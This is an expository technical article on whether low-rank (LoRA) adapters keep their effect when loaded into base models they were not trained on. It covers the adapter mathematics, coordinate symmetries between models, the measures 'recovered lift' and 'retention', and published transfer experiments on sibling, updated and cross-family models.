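# Transfer of low-rank adapters to base models they were not trained on

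## What a low-rank adapter is and the claim that it is useless without its base model

A low-rank adapter is a small file of weight changes that alters how a large neural network, the base model, behaves without modifying the network itself. Developers train an adapter to give a language or image model a skill, a style or specialised knowledge, and load it on top of the base model when they need it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, refers to both the training method and the file. One base model can be used with thousands of adapters, each a tiny fraction of its size.

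Researchers often describe an adapter as worthless without its own base model. Whether this is true matters to anyone who has to replace an old model and would like to keep the adapters. It also matters to a company with a confidential model, which might let an outside researcher leave with an adapter because it is supposedly worthless without that model. The answer depends on what "worthless" means, which other model receives the adapter, and how one measures the result.

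### Weights, activations and the LoRA update

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. A mid-sized language model has several billion of them, mostly arranged in large matrices. A network's activations are the numbers it computes for each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the activations it receives by its weight matrices and passes on the result.

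Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a narrower task. Full fine-tuning moves every weight, so each new task leaves the developer with another complete copy of the model to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small correction beside them. Where the base model uses a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

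W + (α/r)BA

If W maps activations of length d_in to activations of length d_out, then A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero at first and training begins from the exact behaviour of the base model.

An activation x might be 4,096 numbers long. The frozen matrix W still turns it into Wx. The adapter's matrix A reduces x to r numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of x, and B expands those r numbers into a vector as long as Wx. The model scales this vector and adds it to Wx. So the adapter only corrects a vector that the base model computed, and it calculates the correction from activations that also come from the base model.

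The addition can also be made permanent by storing W + (α/r)BA in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original but is also as large. The documentation of PEFT, a widely used software library for adapters, recommends merging when the recipients do not have the base model (Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*). A developer who wants to keep the base model secret can release only the unmerged file, because the merged model contains the base weights.

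For an unmerged adapter, PEFT saves the A and B matrices, each labelled with its layer and weight matrix, plus a short settings file that records r, α, the kinds of matrix adapted and usually the name of the base model. It does not save the base weights, though a developer can list additional layers for it to train and save whole. When someone loads the adapter, the software looks up the base model's name in the settings and fetches that model, according to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. But the name is only a label, which PEFT does not require, and a user can attach the matrices to another model whose layers have the same names and shapes.

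An adapter is much smaller than its base model. For example, a rank-8 adapter might cover two square matrices in each layer of a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, while its A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. The adapter has 64 such pairs, or 4,194,304 numbers in all. PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama2 with LoRA* gives the same count for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 6.74 billion weights, and puts it at 0.06% of the total. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 8 megabytes and the model more than 13 gigabytes.

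Other choices of rank and matrices give larger files. In *Heirloom*, a study of personal adapters on phones, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) count 17.4 million numbers, or 35 megabytes, in a rank-16 adapter for a model with 1.7 billion weights, which is about 1% of the model. Hu and colleagues put a rank-4 adapter for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 at 35 megabytes also, which is one ten-thousandth of the model's 350 gigabytes.

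### Two forms of the claim

In its strong form, the claim is that an adapter either fails to load in any model but its own, or loads and leaves the model no better at the task. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) write in *Trans-LoRA* that an adapter is "tied to its base model and cannot be used without it". Kari (2025) writes in *Activation Manifold Projection* that an adapter trained on Llama-2-7B is "useless on a more advanced model like Mistral ...", a model of similar size. Ramp Labs, the research group of the fintech company Ramp, describes an adapter in *PorTAL* as "welded to one base model".

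The weak form of the claim is that an adapter is of little use on other base models. Some of the trained skill may survive the move, but not enough to avoid retraining. *TiTok* (2025) calls adapters "difficult to transfer to other base models", and *LoRASuite* (2025) describes those trained on earlier model versions as quickly becoming obsolete. In *ReLoRA* (2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues expect an old adapter to be "obsolete or suboptimal" after an update. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, and attached an adapter made for the original model to each of the four resulting models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the adapter did worse on every updated model than on the original, but each updated model still did better with the adapter than without it.

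That result refutes the strong form as a universal claim, but not the weak form. The strong form may appeal to people partly because they confuse two meanings of "cannot be used without it". An adapter certainly needs some base model, since its two matrices cannot generate text on their own, but whether it needs the one it was trained on is an empirical question.

The claim is also ambiguous about what counts as use. Wang and colleagues and Kari both make it to motivate a method for transferring an adapter's skill to a different model. Wang and colleagues use synthetic text, and Kari uses a trained translator between the two models. Their claim is about loading the adapter's matrices unchanged into another base model. An adapter that is useless when copied this way could still be useful after conversion.

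This matters when outsiders fine-tune a model they may not take away, as customers of some commercial services already do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and Anthropic offered it for the older Claude 3 Haiku, while both companies kept their frontier weights protected. Redwood Research, in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, points out that a fine-tuning interface can support many kinds of machine learning research without giving the researcher direct access to the model. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers should have the same level of access as laboratory staff. Suppose an outsider trains an adapter on a confidential model, through such an interface or inside an enclave (an isolated, hardware-protected computing environment),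 and asks to take the file home. If the strong form holds, the company gives away no usable skill by agreeing, and the researcher gets nothing usable on any other model. If the adapter is useful on open models, it is worth taking, and the company has to consider what it would be giving away.

### How the two models can be related

The source model is the one the adapter was trained on, and the target model is the one that receives it. *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, a comparison of transfer methods, found that success depends on how similar the two models' weights are. Most cases in the literature fall under four relations between source and target.

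**Sibling fine-tunes** are models trained further from the same starting weights, such as a chat model and a coding model built from one pretrained release. The group also includes the pretrained release. Their layers, matrix shapes and vocabulary normally match, so an adapter trained on one loads on another without changes. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a study of defences against misuse, trained adapters on the pretrained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and moved them unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions. The differences from adapters trained directly on the instruction-tuned versions were marginal and inconsistent.

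Some new versions of a model differ from their predecessors much more than others do. Chen and colleagues examined a refresh of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that kept its 36 layers and its vocabulary and changed only the weights, through further training. The next generation, Qwen3.5-4B, has 32 layers, and 24 of them use a different attention mechanism that lacks the matrices the old adapter attaches to. Its vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. The change from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini falls in between. The layer count and width stay the same, but only some of the adapter's matrices have a counterpart of the same shape. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* instructs developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the toolkit, because each version matches a particular version of the system model.

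**Models of different sizes within one family** share a general design and usually a tokenizer, which splits text into units. They differ in depth and usually in width. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and Qwen3-4B has 36. When the widths differ, A and B have the wrong shape for the target model and can't be copied to it without conversion.

Models from **different families** come from separate training runs, typically by separate developers with their own data and tokenizers. Some of their matrix shapes may still match, so that part or all of an adapter will load, but loading doesn't show that the adapter will work on the new model.

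Kari's claim that an adapter is "useless" without its base model concerns two models from different families, whereas Xu and colleagues found that adapters still helped when moved between a model and versions of it that had been trained further. The two claims are compatible, and much of the apparent disagreement about adapters comes from applying findings about one kind of relationship between models to another.

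### Lift, recovered lift and retention

Measuring how much of an adapter's benefit remains after transfer requires scoring the target model three times on the same test: with no adapter, with the transferred adapter, and with a native adapter, which is trained directly on the target using the original task data. The native adapter's score usually serves as the ceiling.

An adapter's lift is the score with the adapter minus the score of the unadapted base model. From there the literature goes two ways:

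- recovered lift = lift of the transferred adapter ÷ lift of the native adapter
- retention = score with the transferred adapter ÷ score with the native adapter

They can give very different impressions of the same experiment. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the target model scores 60 without an adapter, 70 with its native adapter, and 62 with the transferred adapter.

| Target model with | Score | Lift | Recovered lift | Retention |
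|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adapter | 60 | 0 | 0% | 86% |
| transferred adapter | 62 | 2 | 20% | 89% |
| native adapter | 70 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The 89% retention figure overstates how much of the adapter's benefit transfers. Retention is 86% even without the adapter, so the transferred adapter lacks four fifths of what the native adapter adds.

Ramp Labs found the same problem with real models. Averaged over 14 multiple-choice tasks, the unadapted Qwen3-8B scored 0.667, native adapters scored 0.795, and an adapter translated from a smaller model scored 0.685. The translated adapter therefore had about 86% retention but only about 14% recovered lift, while the model with no adapter had 84% retention. Kari's main result, that converted adapters achieve 85–95% of the performance of retrained ones, is also a retention figure. The paper does not give the unadapted target's scores alongside it,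 so a reader cannot calculate the recovered lift.

Recovered lift is the better measure of whether an adapter is useless, since a useless adapter scores zero on it and a harmful one scores below zero. In the invented example, a transferred adapter that lowered the target's score to 57 would have a recovered lift of −30%, but its retention would still be 81%. However, recovered lift is unstable when the native adapter adds little. With a native lift of one point, half a point of noise in the transferred score changes the result by fifty percentage points. Ramp Labs reports that earlier transfer papers were close to this case, with trained adapters scoring only about 1% above the base. Recovered lift also depends on the quality of the native adapter, and a transferred adapter can recover more than 100% if the native one is poor.

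Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, which matter to anyone who relies on those answers. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict how individual users tag films, then copied them from the old Qwen3-4B to the refreshed version. Accuracy fell by a moderate 7.2 points, but 23% of the answers that had been right with the old model changed.

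## Theory: why an adapter depends on the model it was trained on

An adapter responds to patterns in its base model's activations. It stores the patterns and its responses as lists of numbers whose meaning depends on how that model arranges its activations. Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights inherit nearly the same arrangement, but separately trained models do not, even when they behave alike.

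### Directions that A reads and B writes

Write a₁, …, aᵣ for the rows of A and b₁, …, bᵣ for the columns of B. Leaving out the constant α/r, the adapter's correction to an activation h is

BAh = (a₁·h)b₁ + … + (aᵣ·h)bᵣ

Each dot product aᵢ·h measures how strongly the activation points in the direction aᵢ, and the adapter adds that amount of bᵢ to the output. Any part of the activation at right angles to all the aᵢ has no effect on this correction. The correction depends only on the product BA, so replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, for any invertible r × r matrix M, leaves it unchanged.

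Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worked out a very simple case. They took a one-layer transformer that completes prompts such as "the spouse of X is" and looked for the smallest rank-one change to its output matrix that replaces one answer with another. If φ is the activation that reaches this matrix when the model processes the prompt, the change is

ΔW = (new answer − old answer)φᵀ / ‖φ‖²

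where each answer is a vector with a 1 in the position of one name and 0 elsewhere. The direction that this adapter reads is the source model's own activation for the prompt. Ordinary training on many examples has a similar result. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes A by a weighted sum of activations that the source model computed on the training text, although the optimisers that developers use in practice distort these sums.

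In a transformer, most of these activations belong to the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Some weight matrices read from it, such as those that produce the queries, keys and values an attention head uses to combine information from different words. Others write to it, such as the output matrices of the attention heads and of the MLP, the block that processes each position separately. An adapter on a query matrix thus reads from the residual stream and writes to the head's internal query space.

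### Small drift between sibling fine-tunes

Suppose that a text produces the activation h in the source model and h + δ in a sibling. Matrix multiplication is linear, so

BA(h + δ) = BAh + BAδ

BAh is the correction that the source model would have received, and BAδ is the error. The error depends only on the part of the drift δ that lies in the row space of A. If the drift were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the eight-dimensional row space of a rank-8 adapter would contain 8/4,096 of its squared length, or about 4% of its length. Training has aligned A with the activations that matter for the task, so A normally captures a much larger share of h. This is why the adapter mostly still works after a small drift.

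Real drift need not be spread evenly, since further training on a related task may move activations along the directions that the adapter reads. The formula also covers only one matrix. The sibling's later layers have changed too, so they may respond differently to the same correction, and errors from one layer feed into the next.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, measured how much siblings share by matching each coordinate (each entry of the activation vector) in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in another. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate in the same position, and between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, all of them did. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate. It matched Qwen2-1.5B, a separately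 pretrained model from the previous generation, on only 0.2%, so a shared family name is weak evidence that two models are siblings.

Shared coordinates do not guarantee a successful transfer. Sweeney copied adapters for SST-2, a test of whether film-review sentences are positive or negative, between the base and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Copying from the mathematics version to the base raised accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844, but copying the other way raised it only from 0.630 to 0.654. In that second direction, fitting a new mapping between the coordinates, including a full rotation, gave accuracies of 0.649 to 0.653, no better than copying. Misaligned coordinates therefore do not explain the failure, which probably comes from changes that the drift formula leaves out.

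### The same function in rotated coordinates

Two models can give identical outputs for every input and still have different activations. Let Q be a rotation matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, so that QᵀQ = I. If we replace every residual-stream activation h with Qh, a matrix W that reads the stream becomes WQᵀ, because WQᵀQh = Wh, and a matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before each block, and a rotation does not change that size. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show that the new model computes the same function, provided the learned scaling factors for individual coordinates are first multiplied into the neighbouring weights. *ARO* (2026) gives the same rule for reading and writing matrices.

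Li and Shen list further changes to a model's weights that don't change its outputs: reordering the attention heads, reordering the hidden units of the MLP, or applying an invertible matrix to a head's queries and cancelling it in the keys. For an adapter on a query matrix, the coordinate systems of both the input and the output can therefore differ between models.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to a copied adapter. Suppose the first coordinate in the source model represents how positive a review is and the second how formal it is, in both the input and output of some matrix. The adapter has A = (1 0) and B = (1 0)ᵀ, so it reads positivity and adds more of it. A positive review with activation (1, 0) receives the correction (1, 0).

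The target model is the same model with both spaces rotated by an angle θ, so the review's activation is (cos θ, sin θ). The copied adapter still reads the first coordinate, cos θ, and writes (cos θ, 0). Positivity in the target lies along (cos θ, sin θ), so the correction's component in that direction is only cos²θ. The adapter also begins to respond to formality. A formal text has the activation (−sin θ, cos θ), so the adapter reads −sin θ and writes (−sin θ, 0), which strengthens formality by sin²θ.

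| Rotation θ | Effect on positivity (wanted) | Effect on formality (unwanted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 75% | 25% |
| 60° | 25% | 75% |
| 90° | 0% | 100% |

At 90° the adapter has its full effect, but on the wrong property. If the input and output spaces rotate by different angles, the useful effect is the product of the two cosines. This product can be negative, in which case the adapter does the opposite of what its developer intended. In high dimensions, a random rotation reduces the useful effect much more than a 60° rotation does. A direction in 4,096 dimensions and its randomly rotated image typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so about 1/4,000 of the effect remains after both reading and writing.

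Someone who knows the rotations can repair the adapter exactly. The target's input activation is h′ = Q_in h, and the correction it needs is Q_out ΔW h. Substituting h = Q_inᵀh′ gives the translated adapter

ΔW′ = Q_out ΔW Q_inᵀ

or, in terms of the two matrices, B′ = Q_out B and A′ = AQ_inᵀ. The translated file has the same rank and, for models of equal width, the same size.

Sweeney tested this by randomly shuffling the residual coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B and flipping their signs at random, a special kind of rotation (or reflection) that left the model's behaviour unchanged. A sentiment adapter reached an accuracy of 0.945 on the original model. Copying it unchanged to the altered model raised accuracy from 0.525 to 0.622, which is 23% of its original gain. The translated adapter reached 0.944, recovering 99.7% of the gain. A translation that used the correct shuffle but ignored the signs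 scored 0.523, no better than no adapter. The copied adapter's 23% is more than the theory predicts for a random shuffle, but on a test with two possible answers and a base model near chance, even a crude push towards one answer might raise the score.

### Permuted neurons and weight arithmetic

The idea began with much simpler networks. Sweeney credits Hecht-Nielsen (1990) with describing how to reorder a network's hidden units without changing its function. Entezari and colleagues later conjectured that such reorderings account for most of the apparent distance between separately trained networks. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) introduced three algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's, so that a developer can average their weights. For two independently trained image classifiers, they could then move in a straight line from one set of weights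 to the other with no rise in error. They also gave a counterexample to the general conjecture.

Transformers have more symmetries, and matching them is harder. Li and Shen measured the barrier, which is the extra loss on the straight path between two separately trained models with the same architecture. The barrier between two Pythia models with a billion weights each was 4.60. Matching the models by their weights alone gave 4.75, while learning the transformations from text reduced it to 0.23. Much of the difference between the two models was therefore a difference in coordinates, and finding the right ones took data. OLMo-7B kept a significantly higher barrier than a Pythia model of similar size.

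Ilharco and colleagues (2023) defined a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the pretrained model's weights. Adding or subtracting task vectors changes a model's behaviour. An adapter's BA is a task vector of low rank, and this arithmetic relies on all the models sharing one set of coordinates. Sweeney demonstrated this with two fine-tuned descendants of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Averaging their weights gave 91% accuracy on news classification. Relabelling one descendant's coordinates did not change its own behaviour, but the average then scored 27%. Mapping the coordinates back restored 91%.

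### Why the adapter file does not determine the translation

Suppose someone has an adapter with weight update ΔW and a target model, and knows how the unadapted source model behaves but does not have its weights. For simplicity, assume that the same rotation Q maps the source's activations to the target's at both the adapter's input and output. The correct translation of the adapter is then QΔWQᵀ, but the adapter file does not contain Q.

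A second source model can be made by rotating the first one's activations by some rotation R. It gives the same output for every input, and the same file loads on it. Its activations correspond to the target's through QRᵀ instead of Q, so the correct translation of the file becomes QRᵀΔWRQᵀ, which is generally a different matrix. Both source models are consistent with everything the holder knows, and each choice of R gives another candidate. Sweeney proves more generally that no rule that depends only on what two models compute can give the map between their coordinates. Such a rule would have to return the same map for both source models because they compute the same function, but the correct maps differ because the models' coordinates differ.

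Rotation leaves some properties of the file unchanged. The holder can still see which layers the adapter changes most. If one layer's adapter writes to the residual stream and a later layer's adapter reads from it, the product of the second adapter's A and the first one's B is also unchanged, since AQᵀQB = AB. The holder can therefore learn part of the adapter's internal structure from the file, but not how that structure is oriented in the target model.

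The argument is weaker in practice, because trained models do not use all rotations equally. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so its units can change order but cannot mix freely. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order, limits rotations of queries and keys to separate two-dimensional planes. In the residual stream, the learned scaling factor on each coordinate allows only reordering and sign flips, unless someone first folds those factors into other weights. Even then, 4,096 coordinates can be reordered and sign-flipped in an enormous number of ways.

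de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether individual coordinates have a shared meaning across 12 language models. They paired each unit of one model with the best-correlated unit of another and measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27, and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was positive for every pair of models but small. Sweeney looked for individual matches between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B and found 28 of 896 coordinates that kept the same partner across different kinds of text. Large models also tend to have a few coordinates with unusually large values, which might serve as landmarks and leave traces in A. Landmarks like these fix only a small part of Q.

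The holder of an adapter can use examples of the task, or of the adapted source model's answers, to find which of the remaining candidate translations works. But a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, twice as many as the 4.2 million numbers in the rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B. With enough task data to fit all of the rotation's parameters, the holder could train a native adapter instead. The old adapter is useful only if it reduces the data needed, or if the holder can estimate the rotation Q from the two models' weights or from their activations on ordinary text, both of which require the source model.

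### Different widths, layer counts and tokenizers

When the two models have different widths, Q becomes a rectangular matrix. Going from a narrower model to a wider one need not lose anything, since *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a rectangular matrix can embed a transformer in a wider one that computes the same function. But many such embeddings exist. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data have linearly related activations, but they accept that the map to a wider model may not be unique. A map from a wider model to a narrower one has to make some directions overlap or disappear.

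A map between real models is rarely an exact rotation, so its transpose does not undo it, and the translation needs a separate map for each direction. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted both maps to move an interpretability tool from a small model to a larger one. They used the large-to-small map for the part that reads activations and the small-to-large map for the part that writes them. An adapter also reads and writes activations, so it needs the two maps in the same places. The transferred tool performed worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it could only detect and write features within a space with as many dimensions as the small model's.

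When two models have different numbers of layers, it is unclear which target layer should receive which pair of adapter matrices. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned maps between the activations of 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The order of the layers roughly carried over, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers, in a mixture that varied with the input. The maps got worse when each target layer could use only one source layer. This makes adapters harder to transfer because they attach to particular layers. Adding the translated corrections of three source layers into one target layer could triple the rank, and fixed weights cannot change the mixture for each input.

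Tokenizers affect which activations correspond between two models. If one model splits a word into two tokens and another keeps it whole, their activations at the fifth token may follow different pieces of text. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, therefore compared activations only at points in the text where all their models had a token boundary. This is enough to fit a map between the models' activations, but an adapter acts at every token, including those with no counterpart in the source model.

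### How alike separately trained models are

Real models have broadly similar activations, though they are not exact rotated copies of one another. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five independently developed models of about a billion weights, each for a different language, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation. The last layers scored between 0.61 and 0.84 on matched text, against about 0.18 for an unmatched comparison.

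Models' representations are much less alike in fine detail than in broad structure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared the distances between sentence representations in 16 models. The distances correlated between models at about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but at about 0.10 among each sentence's closest neighbours. An adapter that responds to a broad property, such as topic, may therefore transfer better to a new model than one that relies on subtle distinctions.

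Scores of this kind also don't show whether two sets of representations use the same coordinates. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes a setting in which more training data made a model's representations of two languages similar in shape, while a linear readout fitted on one language still failed on the other. For adapters, a high score suggests that a useful map between the two models' representations may exist, but it doesn't provide that map.

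Maps fitted between two models' activations work well in some cases. Chen, Merullo and colleagues ran a text through one model up to a chosen layer, mapped the activations to another model of the same family, and let the second model finish. Its prediction loss rose by 8% to 39%, and the largest rise was from a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to a 9-billion-weight one. Kim and colleagues connected five models from different developers at half depth. Given one model's activation for a text, they could pick out another model's activation for the same text at least 99.8% of the time. But they had first screened the candidate models with a simple linear map. The models they kept scored at least 90% on that test, and the ones they rejected scored 5% or less.

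*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports a more negative result. Gorbett and Jana fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then used one model's output layer to turn the other's mapped activations into answers to MMLU questions. With activations from the last layer, accuracy was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% in reverse. With activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way up, it was 0%. The zeros may overstate the problem. Output layers are trained on last-layer activations, so a good map between middle layers could fail this test unless the target's remaining layers also processed the result. The paper also found that success depended heavily on the tokenizers. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text correlated at 0.898 with the share of tokens on which the two tokenizers agreed.

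Sweeney's comparison of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B is the most direct evidence on the formula Q_out ΔW Q_inᵀ. On text not used for fitting, the best rotation explained 15% of the variance in activations, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. Shuffling coordinates and flipping their signs did worse than predicting the average. So a rotation is a poor approximation even between successive generations of models from one developer. An adapter might still transfer if the directions it reads and writes fall within the variation that the linear map captures.

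### Limits on reuse without data

A perfect translation would only restore what the adapter did on its own base model, which may be less than its owner expects. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen, Hoang et al., TMLR 2026) studies combining adapters that each edit a single fact in the same base model, without using new data. For example, one adapter might change whom a person is married to and another where the spouse lives. The paper proves that, in its one-layer transformer, adding the two adapters does not produce the right answer to "where does this person's spouse live?". The question produces an activation that partly overlaps with the ones each adapter reads, so both respond and the output mixes two answers instead of applying one fact after the other. Weighted averages fail in the same way once there are several facts to update.

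The paper then tests this on full-sized models, using invented marriages and addresses. With one adapter for each fact, accuracy on the combined question stayed below 10%, even when the models were prompted to reason step by step. Adding an adapter trained on the combined question helped, though not always in the smaller models or with unfamiliar names. Reuse also worked better when the adapters' training sets shared a solution template, such as a pattern of reasoning or reusable code.

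The theorem applies to a single layer and does not cover moving adapters between models. But it implies that anyone who translates a collection of adapters to a new base model, however accurately, should not expect the collection to solve tasks that combine them.

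## Experiments that copy an adapter unchanged to a related model

In theory, a copied adapter should keep most of its effect on a model closely related to its base model and lose it as the two models' activations become less similar. Researchers have tested this by loading the adapter's matrices A and B unchanged into another model of the same shape and measuring that model's performance. Most tests move an adapter either to a later, further-trained version of its base model or from a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version. The adapter usually keeps some of the skill and sometimes nearly all of it, but the result varies widely from task to task.

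### Copying compared with more elaborate methods

*On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared several ways of moving LoRA weights between versions of a base model. They ranged from simple arithmetic on the weights to Cross-LoRA and ProLoRA, which compute a new adapter for the target model. The tests were ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which contain multiple-choice science questions, and the translation benchmark WMT19. Between related models, direct copying consistently beat the more elaborate methods. Multiple-choice skill transferred fairly easily, but the quality of generated text fell substantially. Success depended on how similar the two models' weights were.

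It makes sense that copying works best between sibling models. Their coordinates already match, so an adapter needs almost no translation, and a method that estimates one can add errors. Sweeney found something similar with sentiment adapters, where fitting a new mapping between two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B did no better than copying.

Multiple-choice tests are less demanding than translation for a model with a copied adapter. The tester usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers and takes the highest. The model can therefore lose much of its confidence in the right answer and still be marked correct, as long as it gives the other options lower probabilities. In translation, the model picks every token from its whole vocabulary, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. If a copied adapter causes serious errors independently on 1% of tokens,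 99% of one-token answers are free of such errors, but only about 37% of 100-token passages are.

Copying an adapter unchanged does not always degrade the generated text. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced ProLoRA, moved adapters between two checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama and found only minor differences between copied, translated and newly trained adapters on two text-generation tasks. The checkpoints are unusually closely related because they come from a single pretraining run, one after 2.5 trillion tokens and the other after 3 trillion.

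### Models that a developer has trained further

In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) report all the scores needed to calculate recovered lift. They trained rank-8 adapters on Mistral-7B for seven tasks, then imitated a developer's update by training Mistral-7B further on OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers. They loaded the old adapters into the updated model and, for comparison, trained native adapters on it.

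| Test | No adapter | Copied adapter | Native adapter | Recovered lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 87.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 87% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 99% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 74.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 97% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 75.1 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 95% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 75.1 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 91% |
| WNLI (ambiguous pronouns) | 57.7 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 104% |
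| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.2 | 41.3 | 35.0 | 132% |

Retraining would have gained almost nothing on these tasks and taken far more compute. For the sentiment task, training an adapter took about 41 GPU-hours, while merging the old one took 30 seconds. Six of the seven tests only require the model to choose between two answers. GSM8K requires a written solution and had the highest recovered lift, but its native adapter may have been a weak standard because Khan and colleagues trained it for only one pass through the data, compared with three to five for the other tasks.

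Khan and colleagues made only a mild update in this experiment, using a rank-64 LoRA. When they updated all of Mistral's weights instead, the old adapters still raised all seven scores, by 1.7 to 20.7 points, but the paper gives no native scores for that model. They also repeated four of the tasks with Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, moving each adapter only to an updated version of its own base, and the copied adapter improved the score every time.

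Their explanation for this success is weaker than the results. They find that the difference between the old adapter and one trained on the new model is tiny beside the model's full weights (0.21 against 16.80 for BoolQ, by a standard measure of matrix size). They argue that the difference must be small because adapters have low rank and base weights do not. But by the same argument the adapter itself would be negligible, and on WNLI it added 25 points. The difference should instead be compared with the size of the adapter.

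Xu and colleagues found much larger losses after a similar kind of update. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on OpenOrca, then added adapters trained before the update for MMLU and for 20News, a task of sorting documents into 20 categories. With the adapters at normal strength, which they treat as equivalent to plain copying, accuracy was 52.4% on MMLU and 35.6% on 20News. The updated model scored 24.5% and 3.7% without an adapter, and 81.4% and 76.2% with one trained from scratch. The old adapters therefore recovered about 49% of the lift on MMLU and 44% on 20News.

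The unadapted scores are close to chance, even though models of this size normally do much better on MMLU. Much of the improvement from native adapters probably came from learning the answer format the test expected, so these figures may reflect the transfer of that format more than of knowledge. The copied adapters also did much better when Xu and colleagues changed the adapters' strength. The best setting combined the old adapters at 1.8 to 1.9 times their normal strength with a weakened copy of the base model's own update, and reached 73.4% on MMLU and 77.2% on 20News.

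Real model releases are a harder test than simulated updates. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) copied adapters from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B and from InternLM2-7B to InternLM2.5-7B. They describe the newer models as updates through continued pretraining. On GSM8K, the copied Qwen adapter scored 40.0% and the native one 84.9%. For InternLM, the scores were 39.5% and 79.6%. But on the programming test HumanEval, the copied Qwen adapter scored 75.6% and the native one 75.0%.

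The tables leave out the unadapted models, so they show how much of the adapted score is retained after copying, but not how much of the adapter's improvement over the base model is recovered. They therefore can't establish that coding skill transfers and mathematical skill does not. The coding adapter scored 62.8% on the old Qwen model and 13 points higher on the new one, a rise that must come from the new model's own ability. The copied adapter may have contributed nothing. On GSM8K, where the old model scored 81.0% with the adapter, copying it may even have done harm.

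The multiple-choice results were also uneven. On four of eight commonsense tests, the copied Qwen adapter beat the native one or came within three points of it. But it scored 35.4% against the native adapter's 94.0% on HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, and 18.1% against 72.6% on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions. Guessing would get about half of the BoolQ questions right, so the copied adapter probably made the model give many answers that the scoring program could not recognise.

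Sweeney found that the 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 share almost no coordinates, which suggests that they were pretrained separately. The 7-billion-weight versions may have a different history, but if they were also pretrained separately, theory predicts the collapse on GSM8K, and the good coding scores came from the target model alone.

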